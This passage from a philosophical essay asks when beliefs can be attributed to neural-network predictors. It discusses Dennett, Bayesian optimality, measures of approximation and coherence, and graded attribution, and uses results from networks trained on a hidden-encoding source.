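The usual reply is that such tables soon become impossibly large. Dennett observes that handling even 10% more inputs tends to make a system more complex by orders of magnitude, so a compact system that handles endless new cases must represent them efficiently. Feder and Urbanke's hidden-encoding source, in which the 16 tokens stand for different pairs in every sequence, illustrates this. There are about $10^{1233}$ possible sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the largest networks had about 26 million parameters.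 Feder and Urbanke point out that no network could go through all 259 million encodings one by one. The test sequences were also new, so the networks could not have stored the answers.

This means a table of histories can't plausibly explain how the networks work, but it doesn't refute Block. A table that is possible only in principle still shows that having a belief is different from behaving as if one had it. Dennett concludes that good behaviour in real systems shows a pattern in what the system does. He treats a matching pattern inside the system as a separate hypothesis, which he finds plausible but far from certain.

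Smaller tables are harder to classify. An agent could count heads and tails and then look up the forecast for each pair of counts, which takes 15 entries for up to four flips. This table seems compatible with belief, because the agent updates a summary of the evidence before looking up a forecast. So to decide whether an agent that uses a table has beliefs, we also need to know whether it looks up whole histories or summaries of them, which the simulation test is meant to determine.

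### Optimal behaviour without Bayesian inference

Wei Ji Ma's *Organizing probabilistic models of perception* (2012) distinguishes the claim that an observer performs optimally from the claim that it uses Bayesian inference, which psychologists often conflate. An agent that updates correctly from a Beta(½, ½) prior is Bayesian, but it is not optimal on coins whose biases are drawn from a uniform distribution.

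An observer can also be optimal without representing its uncertainty. Suppose it has to say whether a light of strength 1 was present. The light appears on one trial in four, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to every reading. To be right as often as possible, the observer should say yes whenever the reading is above 0.77. It could learn this cutoff by trial and error and apply it every time.

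If the noise then doubles on some trials, the best cutoff on those trials is 1.60. An observer that takes the noise into account can adjust at once, while one with a fixed cutoff starts making avoidable mistakes. To attribute a *degree* of belief, we therefore need tasks in which the best choice for a given reading changes with the uncertainty. Even a perfect score on a task with constant noise would not show which kind of observer the agent is.

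### Why there is no universal threshold

A gap below 0.002 bits per prediction does not always justify attributing a belief. The best of Kazemian and colleagues' networks had a gap of 0.0019 bits, but an agent with the wrong prior would have scored about the same. The threshold would also exclude one of Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer networks, which had a gap of 0.0024 bits on the hidden encoding, even though predictors that ignored the hidden structure did far worse.

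Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, explains why a better choice of units would not solve the problem. The classic arguments for Bayesian reasoning divide reasoners into rational and irrational. Some start from axioms, and others use *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability. Every practical approximation counts as irrational under these arguments, so they can't rank approximations.

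The ranking of approximate beliefs by closeness to the exact belief can depend on the distance measure used. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.01, and Agent A gives it a probability of one in a billion while Agent B gives it 0.05. A is closer in total variation (0.01 against 0.04), but B is closer in KL divergence (0.036 bits against 0.218).

The loss from each error depends on the choices the agents face. Suppose they can buy insurance that pays 1 if the event happens. At a price of 0.005, the insurance is worth buying, and A loses an average of 0.005 by turning it down. At a price of 0.02, B wrongly buys it and loses an average of 0.01. If such offers never come up, neither agent loses anything. Farquhar argues that, in general, the expected loss from an approximation depends on the approximation, the data and the utility function together. The largest possible loss is no better as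 a measure, because it depends only on the agent's single worst error.

Farquhar proposes scoring approximations on tasks that rely on typically Bayesian abilities, such as updating step by step. A network can recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly when it learns them all together, yet fail badly when it learns them in successive batches. Farquhar treats such a failure as evidence that the approximation isn't working, but does not treat success as proof of Bayesian inference, because other methods can succeed too.

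Even these tasks can give misleading results. In *active learning*, an agent chooses which examples to have labelled, and choosing well requires knowing where it is most uncertain. But the chosen examples are unrepresentative, and the resulting bias can partly cancel the network's tendency to overfit. Farquhar found that correcting this bias could reverse the ranking of the approximations.

This is a strong case against a universal measure of how good an approximation is. But whether an agent has a belief is a separate question from how much harm its errors do. Agent A treats the event as almost impossible whether or not anyone sells insurance against it. The utility function matters for attribution mainly because it determines how precisely we need to describe the belief.

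In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel defends a more general measure, on which people are more rational the closer their probabilities are to the nearest *coherent* ones, which obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives heads and tails a probability of 0.6 each. A bookmaker could sell them a bet on each side for 0.60, each paying 1 if it wins, and they would lose 0.20 however the coin landed. Moving both probabilities to 0.55 would halve this loss and reduce their total squared error from 0.520 to 0.505, again however the coin landed. So getting closer to coherence can bring some of its benefits before one reaches it.

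Staffel's account also requires choosing a distance measure, although the benefits of getting closer to coherence give some reason to prefer one measure to another. A more serious objection here is that coherence is too easy to achieve. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.99 after a hundred flips of a fair coin can be perfectly coherent. Any next-symbol predictor can be too, since each is Bayesian for some prior. Distance from coherence is more useful for language models that answer related questions in separate prompts, because those answers can conflict.

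The concept of belief can be meaningful without a universal threshold for attributing it. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief are meaningful only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that settles every conceivable case. Representationalists have no sharp threshold either. The philosopher Fred Dretske, for example, thought it was largely a question of terminology how rich an organism's representations must be to count as beliefs.

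### Stating what an attribution covers

A more modest approach is *graded attribution*, which specifies the content of the belief, the tasks on which the agent shows it, the precision of the match, and the rival predictor that the agent beats. Brons (2019) argues in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* that a belief report only describes what someone believes and never captures it in full detail, which is a philosophical reason to specify the precision. On this view, reporting a belief to within a few percentage points is normal practice.

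The hidden-encoding source is a good test case because its structure is hard to find and it has an obvious alternative predictor for comparison, the Bayesian one that ignores the pairs. After 1,024 tokens, the gap between this alternative and the Bayes-optimal predictor is 0.086 bits. The table shows what fraction of that gap each of Feder and Urbanke's networks closed. Each design had two training runs.

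| Layers | Training sequences | Gap to Bayes (bits) | Fraction of the rival's gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 and 0.096 | −22% and −11% |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 and 0.082 | −5% and 5% |
| 4 | 6.4 million | 0.071 and 0.037 | 17% and 57% |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 and 0.019 | 20% and 79% |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 and 0.0018 | 97% and 98% |

One could say that, after 1,024 tokens of a new sequence from the training source, the eight-layer networks forecast as if they believed that the tokens stood for pairs whose coordinates followed separate chains. By Pinsker's inequality, their forecasts differ from the ideal ones by at most 3 percentage points in total variation on average. They close at least 97% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the pairs and the ideal one.

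Three of the four two-layer networks did worse than the rival and the fourth did only slightly better, so their scores don't support this attribution. The networks may still have used the pairs, because a network that used the structure badly could also score below zero.

The four-layer networks show that such an attribution applies to a particular network and not to a design. With the longer training, one run closed 20% of the gap and the other 79%. To interpret these figures, it helps to consider a stronger rival that is told the encoding but estimates what follows each of the 16 tokens separately. It has to learn 128 numbers, compared with 240 for the original rival and 58 for a predictor that uses the separate chains fully. If total regret grows as $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 t$ for $k$ unknown numbers, regret on the next prediction is about

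$$\frac{k}{2t\ln 2},$$

or 0.090 bits for the stronger rival. The formula also gives 0.169 bits for the original rival, whose actual regret was 0.124, so the stronger rival's true figure could be as low as 0.066.

The four-layer run that closed 79% had a regret of 0.056 bits, lower than either estimate of the stronger rival's regret. It therefore probably combined evidence from different tokens, as someone who believed in separate chains would. The run that closed 20% had a regret of 0.107 bits, so this is no evidence that it did the same. The eight-layer networks close more than 90% of the stronger rival's gap, even with the lower estimate of its regret.

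Attributing approximate beliefs to the eight-layer networks also has limits. After 256 tokens, their gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that their predictions are within about 9 percentage points of the ideal predictor's on average. We also can't tell whether the networks have the right degree of confidence in a particular encoding. After 1,024 tokens, the encoding is nearly certain from the evidence, and revealing it would reduce the ideal predictor's regret by only 0.0005 bits. The networks' gaps are more than three times as large, so we can't tell from their loss at that point whether they are nearly or completely sure of the encoding.

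### What would each account accept?

The eight-layer networks meet the conditions for belief better on some accounts than on others. The table includes two more accounts from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to tend to act, infer or be surprised in certain ways. *Functionalists* hold that a state's causes and effects make it a belief.

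| Account | What would be sufficient | Evidence from the eight-layer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationist | Attributing the belief predicts behaviour better than simpler descriptions do | Good, for forecasts on this source |
| Dispositionalist | The agent also responds appropriately in other relevant situations | Partial, since the only response is a forecast |
| Functionalist | Evidence produces a state that then guides inference and choice | Indirect, since nobody has isolated the state |
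| Representationalist | An internal state represents the pairing, and the agent uses it | Indirect, for the same reason |

Researchers could look for the internal state directly. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the networks count what follows each token, compare the counts to identify which tokens share a coordinate, and then make a forecast. If they are right, changing a network's record of which tokens belong together should change its forecasts in a predictable way. Gibson and colleagues ran this kind of test when they intervened on memorised Markov chains. A positive result would satisfy many representationalists, but those who require a belief to guide action would still want evidence from an agent that makes choices.

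An agent that does make choices can have low regret and still forecast poorly. The agent in the two-pull bandit, for example, greatly overestimates arm A after one head but is still right to pull it. From that choice alone, an interpretationist could say only that the agent thinks A is better than 0.55, which is true. A forecast, or a series of Nayebi's threshold bets, would show that its estimate is badly wrong.

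An agent can also forecast well but choose poorly. In the two-pull bandit, Thompson sampling has about four times the regret of always taking the safe option. It pulls the coin with probability 0.45 before it has any evidence, 0.70 after a head and 0.20 after a tail, which are the probabilities that a success rate drawn from its belief state is above 0.55. Because its choices change with its beliefs, there is a better case for attributing beliefs about the coin to Thompson sampling than to an agent that always takes the safe option. Its higher regret comes from a poor rule for acting on those beliefs.

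System B is a harder case. An interpretationist can predict its reports by attributing the belief, but has to ignore that belief to predict its classifications. Dennett accepts that interpretation gives no clear verdict when someone's behaviour conflicts in this way. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, has argued that his view handles such "in-between" cases better than representationalism does, but Moore and Botterill (2023) reject that claim in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. A graded attribution can describe System B accurately without settling this dispute. On such an attribution, System B holds the right belief in its reports, but its classifications give no evidence of that belief.
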